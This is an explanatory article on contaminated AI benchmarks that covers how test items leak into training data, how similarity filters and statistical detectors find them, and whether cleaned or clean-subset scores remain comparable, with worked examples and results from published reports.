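# Cleaning contaminated AI benchmarks: what is removed or rewritten, and whether scores stay comparable

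## Contaminated test items and the ways of cleaning a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An item is one question or task, together with the reference answer or tests used to grade responses. The benchmark GSM8K has a test set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and a grader runs the model's code to see whether it works. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

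The US standards agency NIST points out in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that this number can be used to measure either how well the model does on these particular items or how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. Most people use the 1,319 problems as a sample, to find out whether a model can do school arithmetic.

The sample is only informative if the model was not trained on it. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where most benchmarks are also available. Contamination, or a leak, means that benchmark items are in a model's training data, word for word or reworded. The model can then answer some items from memory. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with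 prior access to the answer key, so that their scores alone cannot distinguish them.

### How items reach the training data

The simplest way for test items to enter training data is through a web crawler that collects the files in which a benchmark appeared. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists three other routes: blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that preserve a problem's structure; question-and-answer collections that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions; and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard rank. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so a developer who blocks the official copy may still pick up another one.

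Some benchmarks are built from material that is already public. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, takes its items from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks.

Test items can end up in training data by accident. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, which is unusual, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* and found that one of the datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim. The Olmo team had screened its data for leaks but missed this one, and it reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error.

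Most developers don't release their training data, so evidence of contamination has to come from the model's own output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) by giving them benchmark questions and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same test sets, with reference answers, none of which had been in its input. This method recovered 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K from ERNIE, compared with 9% and under 1% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. One of the recited programming problems kept a typo, "examble", from the original. Only complete matches counted, so these rates are probably lower bounds. They cannot show whether anyone put the items in the training data on purpose.

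Contamination is harder to trace when it comes through synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If that model was trained on the benchmark, or someone gives it test questions as seeds, reworded items can end up in the next model's training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists synthetic data and samples distilled from other models among the things that may remain after a developer deletes the exact questions.

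How much leaks this way is uncertain. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), researchers had models write new questions about the passages in two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA, and checked 50 questions for each by hand. Nine of the DROP questions paraphrased existing ones, while none of the CondaQA questions did. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audited some 10.5 million documents that a model had produced by rephrasing web text. In the worst configuration, 0.057% of documents shared a ten-word sequence with any benchmark item. But a ten-word match finds verbatim copies, which a model that rephrases its source would mostly not produce.

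Rewordings of test items are common in Olmo 3's training data, whatever their origin. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and of 76% of the test items from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. They used a broad definition, counting a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers would have written many times even if MBPP had never existed.

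### What a leak does to the score

Training on test items can greatly raise a model's score on them. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Mistral model on the same number of examples. One copy was trained only on general instruction data. The other's training data also included a set of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, with each item appearing three times. On those items, the first copy scored 45% and the second 89%.

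Contamination can also have little or no effect on scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require written solutions. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies, then rose sharply to the ceiling at around a hundred. These models had at most 344 million parameters, and larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, so the thresholds should not be applied to commercial systems.

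Singh (2026) concludes in *LeakScale* that exposure to test items and the effect of that exposure are separate measurements. An item can be in the training data without changing any of a model's answers, so the number of points to subtract can't be worked out just from knowing that 30% of a benchmark has leaked.

### Why clean the benchmark, and not the training data or the calendar

The word "decontamination" refers to two different jobs. One is done before training, when the developer searches the training data for benchmark items and deletes any it finds. Current methods both miss duplicates and delete problems that are not leaks. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published procedures on the reworded duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. In the collections of training problems audited for *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a permissive similarity threshold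 mostly deleted problems that were not leaks, such as those that used a familiar template with different numbers.

The other job starts after the leak. The model exists, its developer is not going to retrain it, and an outside evaluator usually cannot see what it learned from. The evaluator can still change the test. Cleaning a benchmark means this second job. (Chai and colleagues, among others, leave the test alone and intervene in the model while it answers, to suppress memorised responses. They are after the same corrected score by another road.)

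One reason to clean a benchmark rather than replace it is that new tests are expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000, or roughly $270 a question, and the makers of the benchmark HLE set aside $500,000 to collect theirs (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*). The expense may also recur, because a new test can leak as soon as it is public (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*).

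The other reason is continuity. An old benchmark comes with years of published results, which make a new model's score more meaningful. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI institutes, advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider whether others have already reported results on it. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that a constantly changing test makes it hard to follow progress over time.

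However, they do not see repair as the answer, because they think both removal and rewording tend to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty. They would rather see future benchmarks published in an encoded form that a model can answer but not learn from. Even if that works, it comes too late for GSM8K. The possible change in difficulty is also the weak point of the continuity argument, since a repaired benchmark keeps its old name but someone still has to check whether its scores are comparable with the old ones.

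### Four operations on one word problem

Take an invented item:

*A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 of the rolls. How many rolls are left?*

The answer is 27. Suppose that the problem and its answer have leaked.

With removal, the evaluator deletes every item that looks leaked and computes the score on the rest, the clean subset. Evaluators usually find leaked items by similarity filtering, which flags items that resemble training text. Any leaked items the filter misses stay in the test and keep inflating the score. The deleted items may also be unrepresentative of the full test. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data, so deleting all the duplicated problems would leave a harder test.

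Rewriting changes an item's wording but keeps its meaning and answer: *Each of a baker's 6 trays holds 12 rolls. After customers have bought 45 rolls, how many does the baker still have?* A model that memorised only the original wording may no longer be able to produce the answer from memory. But the answer is still 27, so a model that matches the new wording to the original problem can still give the memorised answer.

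Experiments have produced different results on how much rewording test items reduces the effect of contamination. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, the gain from contamination disappeared when the problems were reworded. In Singh's experiment, on models of 7 and 31 billion parameters, the average gain was almost the same on paraphrases (6.28 percentage points) as on the exact tasks (6.33). Model size may partly explain the difference, and so may the kind of information that leaked. Singh's models had learned a single hidden fact linking each task to its correct option, which paraphrasing leaves intact, whereas Schaeffer's had to reproduce whole solutions.

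Regeneration turns the old item into a new one with a different answer, such as *A baker fills 8 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 52 of the rolls. How many rolls are left?* The answer is now 68, so a model that repeats the old answer, 27, gets it wrong. A model that has memorized the method (multiply, then subtract) still has some advantage. Someone also has to check that the new answer is right and that the new problem is about as hard as the old one.

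Replacement discards the whole set. New authors write a fresh test, called a matched replacement set, to the same specification, with the same topics, the same number of reasoning steps and, they hope, the same difficulty. The closest question to the one about the baker might be about a library that receives 4 boxes of 30 books and lends out 75, or there might be no similar question, because the match is between sets, not individual questions. An evaluator can therefore check the match only on totals and other properties of the whole set.

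### The score that nobody sees

All four operations are meant to estimate the uncontaminated score, which is what a model would have scored on the original benchmark if no items had leaked. If a model scores 88% on a leaked test but would have scored 80% without the leak, its uncontaminated score is 80% and the other 8 points are inflation.

Directly measuring what a contaminated model would have scored without training on the leaked items requires a second model with the same training minus those items. Only the developer could make one, and they would first need to know what had leaked, then do another training run. Angulo and colleagues argue that for closed models the truthful entry under contamination is often "unknown".

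The shortcuts all have flaws. An evaluator can compare a model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked items, but Singh notes that the two groups may also differ in difficulty, format or popularity. An evaluator can also check whether the model recites a problem, but a model that can do so might have solved it anyway. Chai and colleagues use the contaminated model's base model as a stand-in for an uncontaminated twin, requiring only that it be less contaminated. This is sensible when the leak happened during fine-tuning, but it would not work for a descendant of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, because most of HumanEval was already in that base model.

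Researchers who want a known uncontaminated score for comparison take a model that they have reason to think is clean, train a copy of it on the benchmark, and compare the two. This gives them an uncontaminated score for the model they used in the experiment, but not for the commercial models on a leaderboard.

A drop in accuracy on a cleaned benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing what the model would have scored had it never seen the test items. Suppose a model's score falls from 88% to 80% after an evaluator rewrites the items. The rewriting may have removed 8 points that came from memorization, or it may have removed none and only made the questions harder to follow. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier work on this point.

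### Two demands that pull apart

Memorizing the original items should not help a model on a cleaned benchmark. A model that has not seen those items should score the same on both versions, so that new scores stay comparable with old ones. Sun and colleagues measure these two properties as contamination resistance and fidelity, comparing results item by item.

Comparing results item by item matters because total scores can match by accident. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the first and second questions correctly on one version of a test and the fourth and fifth on the other. Its accuracy is the same on both, but the two versions may well be testing different things. A little disagreement is unavoidable, because a model that samples its responses can get the same item right on one try and wrong on the next. Hou and colleagues therefore prefer to compare solve probabilities,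 the chance that one sampled response to a given item is correct.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged keeps a clean model's score the same, apart from sampling noise, but a contaminated model keeps its whole advantage. Replacing GSM8K with a history quiz, an example from Sun and colleagues, makes it useless to have memorised that the baker has 27 rolls left, but a clean model's score on the quiz doesn't measure its arithmetic. The four operations fall between these extremes, and the same edit often helps meet one demand but makes the other harder to meet. For example, changing 6 trays of 12 to 8 trays of 15 makes the memorised 27 useless, but also changes the calculation.

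## Similarity filtering: how overlapping items are found

Similarity filtering compares each benchmark item with the training data and flags the item if it finds a close enough match. Most published filters come from model developers, who run the same comparison before training to decide which documents to delete. Filters differ in what they count as a match, from an identical string to the same problem in other words, and this strongly affects what they find.

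### Shared word sequences

The oldest filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). They list every n-gram in a benchmark item and check whether any of them occurs in the training data.

The item about the baker shows how this works with runs of eight words:

*A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 of the rolls. How many rolls are left?*

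These 20 words contain 13 runs of eight, starting with "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls". If a web page in the training data has the problem verbatim, all 13 runs match and the filter flags the item. Now suppose the training data has only the paraphrase:

*Each of a baker's 6 trays holds 12 rolls. After customers have bought 45 rolls, how many does the baker still have?*

The longest run of words the two versions share, ignoring punctuation and capitals, is "rolls how many", so the filter finds no match. A much smaller change, replacing "rolls" with "buns" throughout the original, would also avoid a match, because the longest shared run would be seven words and a match requires eight.

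Developers have never agreed on how long an overlap must be to count as contamination. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination in its GPT-3 report and a shared string of 50 characters in its GPT-4 report. In the baker item, the first 50 characters end at "sells".

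Under both rules, a single match is enough, however long the item is. Meta used a graded measure in its 2023 report on Llama 2. It counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a run of more than ten tokens that also occurred in the training data, then calculated the share of contaminated tokens in each item. Items below 20% counted as clean and items at 80% or above as "dirty". For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used runs of eight tokens and chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark. A graded measure makes sense for long items, because a 300-word question that shares one stock phrase with a web page has probably not leaked.

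Spiesberger and colleagues compared what nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about their filters. The reported n-gram lengths ranged from 10 to 20, and every specific method named compares strings of text. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it doesn't explain how the filter works.

### A current filter in detail

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes its filter more fully than most. The team adapted an existing tool from the Allen Institute for AI. The filter works as follows:

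1. It splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage that the question is about.
2. It looks for sequences from the items in every training document. For questions, these sequences are eight tokens long; the tool's default is five.
3. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token to see how far the overlap goes.
4. It scores the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
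5. It deletes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

Splitting the item helps avoid a common kind of false positive. Reading-comprehension questions often quote a public text, such as an encyclopedia article, that matches the passage word for word but contains neither the question nor the answer. Once the item is split, a document that copies only one part scores lower than one that copies the whole item. The weighting reduces the effect of stock phrases like "which of the following statements is true", which appear in many documents unrelated to the benchmark.

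The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and deleted matches for the 18 on which it reports results. In the main count, this removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. About 172,000 of the matches were close to exact copies, with similarity scores of at least 0.95.

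The K2 Team states that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated test items. This is a serious gap for a corpus with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The low match rate suggests that the corpus contained few copies of test items, but it does not rule out many leaks in paraphrased or translated form. The filter found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions.

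Reworded GPQA questions also got into the training data of Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model that a German consortium presented in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The consortium disclosed its training data, and outsiders found GPQA test questions there after the release. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the questions were in a dataset meant to teach the model test formats using only rephrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. The rephrased GPQA test questions, including some from Diamond, appeared in both English and machine-translated German. In a revised report in July, the consortium attributed the error to GPQA not being split into training and test portions on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

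An eight-token filter that compared this dataset with the English originals would find very little overlap in the German versions, and it could easily miss the English rewordings too.

### What rephrased items can do to a score

Yang and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from rewordings that an n-gram filter misses. They had a strong language model rephrase each test item, and rephrase it again if a filter still found a match. Then they fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the rephrased tests. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K. These scores were similar to GPT-4's at the time.

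The n-gram filter missed the rephrased items because the researchers had kept only rewordings that got past it. The models also saw the test items far more often than in a typical accidental leak. For MMLU, they trained on the rephrased test 16 times. The experiment therefore shows how large a hidden leak can get, but not how often such leaks happen.

Other filters caught many of the rewordings. One kind uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|) for two vectors a and b, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter flags an item if its similarity to some training text exceeds a threshold. In the baker example, "bought" and "sells" would no longer prevent a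 match.

Yang and colleagues tested several filters on items from three MMLU subjects. Each test used 100 pairs of an item and its rewording, plus 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter tested by Yang and colleagues | Exact copies | English rewordings | Chinese translations |
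|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings (multilingual BERT) | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Embeddings, then a language model's judgment | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

The embedding filters worked well in some cases and failed in others. The multilingual filter detected almost all the Chinese translations but scored 0.111 on English rewordings of US history questions.

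### Retrieval followed by a judge

The last row of the table is the LLM decontaminator, proposed by Yang and colleagues. They use an embedding search to find the k training examples closest to each test item, then use a strong language model, GPT-4, to check whether one item in each pair is a rephrased version of the other.

The search makes the method practical by reducing the number of comparisons. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, has about 20,000 examples. Having GPT-4 compare each of them with HumanEval's 164 items would take about 3.3 million comparisons. With k = 1, it takes 164, which was enough to find rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval items, or 12.8% of the benchmark. In a blog post on the same work, Yang, Chiang and colleagues report that the decontaminator also found rephrased items in StarCoder-Data, a large collection of code, even though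 its makers had removed files that contained HumanEval's problem descriptions or solutions.

The search can also miss duplicates, which then never reach the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar two-step method on Olmo 3's training data but checked many more neighbors. The closest training example was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. They found duplicates for 76% when they checked the closest 100 examples in each dataset, so a search with k = 1 would have missed most of these problems.

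The judge also makes mistakes. The same researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The model recognized at least 96% of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But when one task was only a special case of the other, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.

Even a flawless judge would need a definition of a duplicate. Yang and colleagues found a training problem in GSM8K that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers, and they leave open whether this is contamination. The same question applies to the baker with 8 trays of 15 rolls. Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition counts both cases as contamination, and their high contamination figures depend heavily on this choice. When they sorted the duplicate pairs by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9%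 of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases in the same language together made up 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 21.5% of the MBPP pairs.

### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues call training items that match a test item in content but not in wording "semantic duplicates", and they call training on them "soft contamination". Even combined, the published procedures and standard baselines they tried removed only 10.87% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

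Such duplicates affect many test items but make up a small share of the training data. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the nearest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. To test whether so few could matter, the researchers used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They had found no duplicates of it in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they could control the number of duplicates. They wrote four semantic duplicates for each of 125 items, put these 500 into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on it. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on 10,000 clean examples.

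After ten passes through the training data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the 125 items with duplicates in that data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items, which had no duplicates there. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain spreads to the rest of the benchmark but mostly not to other benchmarks of the same kind. If they are right, even a perfect filter cannot fully remove the effect of contamination, because the items it keeps may be easier for a model that trained on duplicates of the items it removed.

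This result has several limitations. The number of duplicates per item was realistic, but all 125 items were duplicated at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The two versions of Olmo 3 did equally well on the unduplicated items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version got worse. The control benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, which made broader learning difficult to detect.

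In a separate experiment, semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This looks more like improvement at short Python problems than inflation. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one type lowered the score by more than 8 points.

### False positives and the choice of threshold

A looser filter catches more rewordings but also flags more items that have not leaked. Even plain n-gram filters can wrongly flag multiple-choice items. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that a filter would match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". False matches like this explain how the 10-gram filter could score only 0.816 on exact copies in one subject.

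No single cut-off for embedding similarity suits a whole benchmark, because questions resemble each other more in some subjects than in others. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, 60–85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so a filter with that cut-off would wrongly flag the other 15–40% and miss all duplicates below 0.8.

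These false positives share a topic with a test item, but the evidence so far suggests that training on them does little to raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the closest training examples that were not duplicates, its MuSR score went from 66.0% to 68.6% with examples from one dataset and to 65.3% with examples from another.

The similarity threshold determines how many items are left and how many of those have leaked. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked. A strict definition of similarity might flag 100 leaked items and 10 clean ones, leaving 890 items, of which 11% have leaked. A loose definition might flag 180 leaked items and 300 clean ones. Only 4% of the remaining 520 items would have leaked, but the filter would have unnecessarily removed more than a third of the clean items.

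### Filtering without the training data

All the filters so far need the training data. Outsiders don't have that data for a closed model, but they can search an open corpus such as Olmo 3's instead. A match there shows that the item is in circulation, but not that a particular closed model was trained on it. Outsiders can also test the model itself for signs that it has memorized the item, for example by checking whether it can continue the item word for word. The next section covers this method.

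An outsider who can see the probabilities that a model gives to each token can use a finer-grained method. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text. A detector called Min-K% averages the lowest token probabilities in an item. If this average is fairly high, the model was probably trained on the item. Such detectors are imperfect, as Chai and colleagues point out, and they miss some leaked items.

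Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, select which items to keep so that, on average, the share of leaked items among them stays below a limit the evaluator chooses. Statisticians call this average share the false discovery rate, where a "discovery" is an item declared clean.

The method starts by assuming that every item has leaked, then looks for evidence against this. It needs a reference set of texts that the model was almost certainly trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles. An item's p-value is the fraction of these texts that look at least as unfamiliar to the model as the item does. A small p-value suggests that the item is new to the model. The researchers combine the p-values from six detectors into one, giving more weight to detectors that identify more clean items.

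The evaluator then uses a standard rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to choose how many items to keep. The evaluator sorts the n items by p-value, smallest first, and keeps everything up to the last position j where the p-value is at most j × α / n, where α is the chosen limit. With 100 items and a limit of 10%, the 40th p-value would have to be at most 0.04. If that is the last position to pass, the evaluator keeps 40 items and can expect no more than four of them to have leaked.

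Zhang and colleagues tested this on three collections of text and three models, aiming for at most 15% leaked items among those kept. The actual share never exceeded 10.1%, whereas single detectors without the procedure left as much as 29.2%. In some settings the method kept practically all the clean texts, but on BBC news articles with one of the models it kept only about half.

Comparing several models on one benchmark is harder, because an item may have leaked to one model and not to another. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) shows that it isn't enough to filter for each model separately and keep the items that pass every time. In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit on the share of leaked items in each model's filtered list, 37% of the items on all four lists had leaked to at least one model. Fewer items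 are on all four lists than on any single list, so the same few missed leaks can make up a larger share of them.

Liu and colleagues give each item the largest of its p-values across the models, so that it passes only if it appears new for every model. Without adjustment, this rule is far too strict. Suppose an item has leaked to eight models and its eight p-values are independent. The chance that all of them fall below 0.1 is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, although the rule allows one in ten. Liu and colleagues therefore use the items with the strongest signs of leakage to estimate how the largest p-values of leaked items are distributed, and rescale the values to match. In one test this raised the share of clean items kept from 9.4% to 44.7%, so more than half were still lost. The guarantee for the rescaled version holds only as the number of items grows large.

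Both guarantees depend on a reference set whose texts get the same kind of scores from the detectors as leaked benchmark items would. Encyclopedia articles may not, because they differ so much from exam questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using the public training portions of benchmarks, which developers routinely include in their training data, and matching these texts to the test items in topic and length.

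A better reference set would not help with reworded items, because Liu and colleagues count an item as contaminated only if that item itself is in the training data. A test question that the model has seen only in paraphrase, or in German, counts as clean. An evaluator could therefore keep leaked items below the promised 10% and still have a benchmark in which every item has a semantic duplicate in the training data.

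## Removing leaked items: what the remaining score means

Once a filter has flagged some items, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Three calculations are common, and none of them needs new questions or new responses:

- The clean-subset score is the model's accuracy on the unflagged items.
- The gap is its accuracy on the flagged items minus its accuracy on the unflagged ones.
- The zero-credit score counts every flagged item as wrong and still divides by the full number of items.

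Suppose a model has never seen any of the 1,000 items in a benchmark. The filter flags 300 items, which happen to be easy, and the model gets 240 of them right (80%). It gets 420 of the other 700 right (60%).

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (240 + 420) / 1,000 | 66% |
| Clean subset | 420 / 700 | 60% |
| Gap | 80% − 60% | 20 points |
| Zero credit | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |

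This model has memorized none of the test items, so its uncontaminated score is its original score, 66%. But it scores 60% on the clean subset and 42% when leaked items get zero credit, and the 20-point gap between its scores on leaked and clean items looks like strong evidence of memorization.

Let f be the share of flagged items, a the accuracy on them and c the accuracy on the rest. The original score is f·a + (1 − f)·c. Scoring only the unflagged items lowers it by f·(a − c), which is zero only if the model does equally well on both groups. Counting flagged items as wrong lowers it by f·a, which is above zero whenever the model gets any flagged item right, for whatever reason.

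The gap between the original score and the clean-subset score can also understate the effect of a leak. Suppose the 300 flagged items are hard, so that the model would get only 40% of them right without a leak, and memorization raises this to 60%. Both scores are then 60% and the gap is zero, although the leak raised the original score from 54% to 60%.

### Why flagged items differ from the rest

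Leaks don't hit items at random, so a clean-subset score isn't a fair estimate of the uncontaminated score. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that easy items are plausibly shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online, so a somewhat higher score on suspicious items would be expected even if leakage had no effect on scores.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and compared ten models' accuracy on the items it found and the items it didn't. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on the online items and 75% on the rest. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks, they did worse on the online items. On questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, they scored 74% on the online items and 79% on the rest. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise. Still, memorization alone should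 not make the online items harder, so the two groups must also differ in some other way.

An item's topic and origin also affect how likely it is to be online. Items taken from student exams turned up online more often than items written by crowdworkers, because study sites copy exam questions as flashcards and practice material. Older benchmarks don't necessarily have more of their items online. Balepur and colleagues found almost none of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark from 2019, but 47% of the newer TruthfulQA. Most of the items their web search flagged were online, but the search missed many others that were.

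Removing flagged items can also make comparisons between models unfair. Developers usually flag items by searching their own training data, so different models are scored on different sets of questions. Suppose that two equally able models both score 66% on the benchmark in the example, and neither has memorized any items. If one developer's filter flags the 300 easy items and the other's flags nothing, their clean-subset scores are 60% and 66%. The second model looks better only because its score still includes the easy items.

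Joint filtering avoids this by keeping only the items that pass the filter for every model. However, the shared test gets shorter with each model added and may be much harder than the original.

### The clean subsets of GPT-3 and Llama 3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, used clean subsets because a bug had interfered with the developers' attempt to delete benchmark items from the training data. Some items remained, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The developers instead flagged items in the benchmarks, mostly by the 13-word rule described earlier, removed them, and compared GPT-3's score on the rest with its score on the full set.

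The filter flagged over half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing them barely changed most scores. Many flags were false alarms. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, the filter flagged more than 90% of the items, but in every case the developers checked by hand, the training data contained the passage and not the questions and answers. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, seemed to have leaked substantially, but the score on its unflagged items was within 0.5% of the score on the full test.

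The exceptions show how hard it is to interpret a drop. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the filter flagged 29% of items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the remainder. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the question writers had copied the easier items from web pages and that the clean subset was harder. They couldn't prove it, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk. On a word-unscrambling task, the flagged items were mostly trivial ones such as "kayak = kayak", and removing them made the task harder.

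The report also acknowledges the opposite danger, that memorization could inflate a score but the clean subset could be easier, which would hide the inflation. It considers this unlikely because so many of the changes were close to zero and small models showed much the same pattern. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on open training data, also found similar scores on full and clean sets for most tasks. On BoolQ and SQuAD, two benchmarks with heavy overlap, its model scored slightly higher without the items that overlapped most.

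Meta's report on Llama 2 found larger effects. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on items with heavy overlap than on the others, by 7.4 points on HellaSwag and 9.8 points on MMLU's humanities questions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a different detection method and found gaps of 7.3 and 8.5 points. The agreement makes it likely that the gaps are real, but provides little evidence about whether they come from memory or from easier questions.

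Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used this comparison to choose the filter. They define the estimated performance gain as the full score minus the clean-subset score, which is f·(a − c) in the notation above. Since nobody knows which overlaps give a model an advantage, they prefer the filter settings that give the largest estimated gain. They tested four filters on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and concluded that developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination and that the cut-off should be chosen separately for each model.

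They also describe comparisons of this kind as only correlational. In the example at the start of this section, even the model with no memory has an estimated performance gain of 6 points. A search for the largest gain can favor settings that catch real leaks or, equally, settings that happen to separate easy items from hard ones.

Meta largely followed this advice for Llama 3. For each benchmark, it chose the cut-off with the largest statistically significant gain across three model sizes. The table shows some results from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with gains in percentage points.

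| Benchmark | Items flagged | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |

Subtracting these numbers from the scores would be a mistake. The largest model scored 85.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so a gain of 41 points means it scored about 45% on the 5% of items that were left. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 quite different reasoning tasks, and there is no reason to think that so few items have the same mix of tasks as the full benchmark.

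The PIQA and HellaSwag rows are also suspicious because the gain is almost the same for models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from contamination as long as they have room to improve, so a difference in difficulty would explain this pattern more naturally than memorization would. OpenAI made the same argument about PIQA four years earlier. The argument is suggestive at best, since scores near the ceiling could also limit the larger model's gain.

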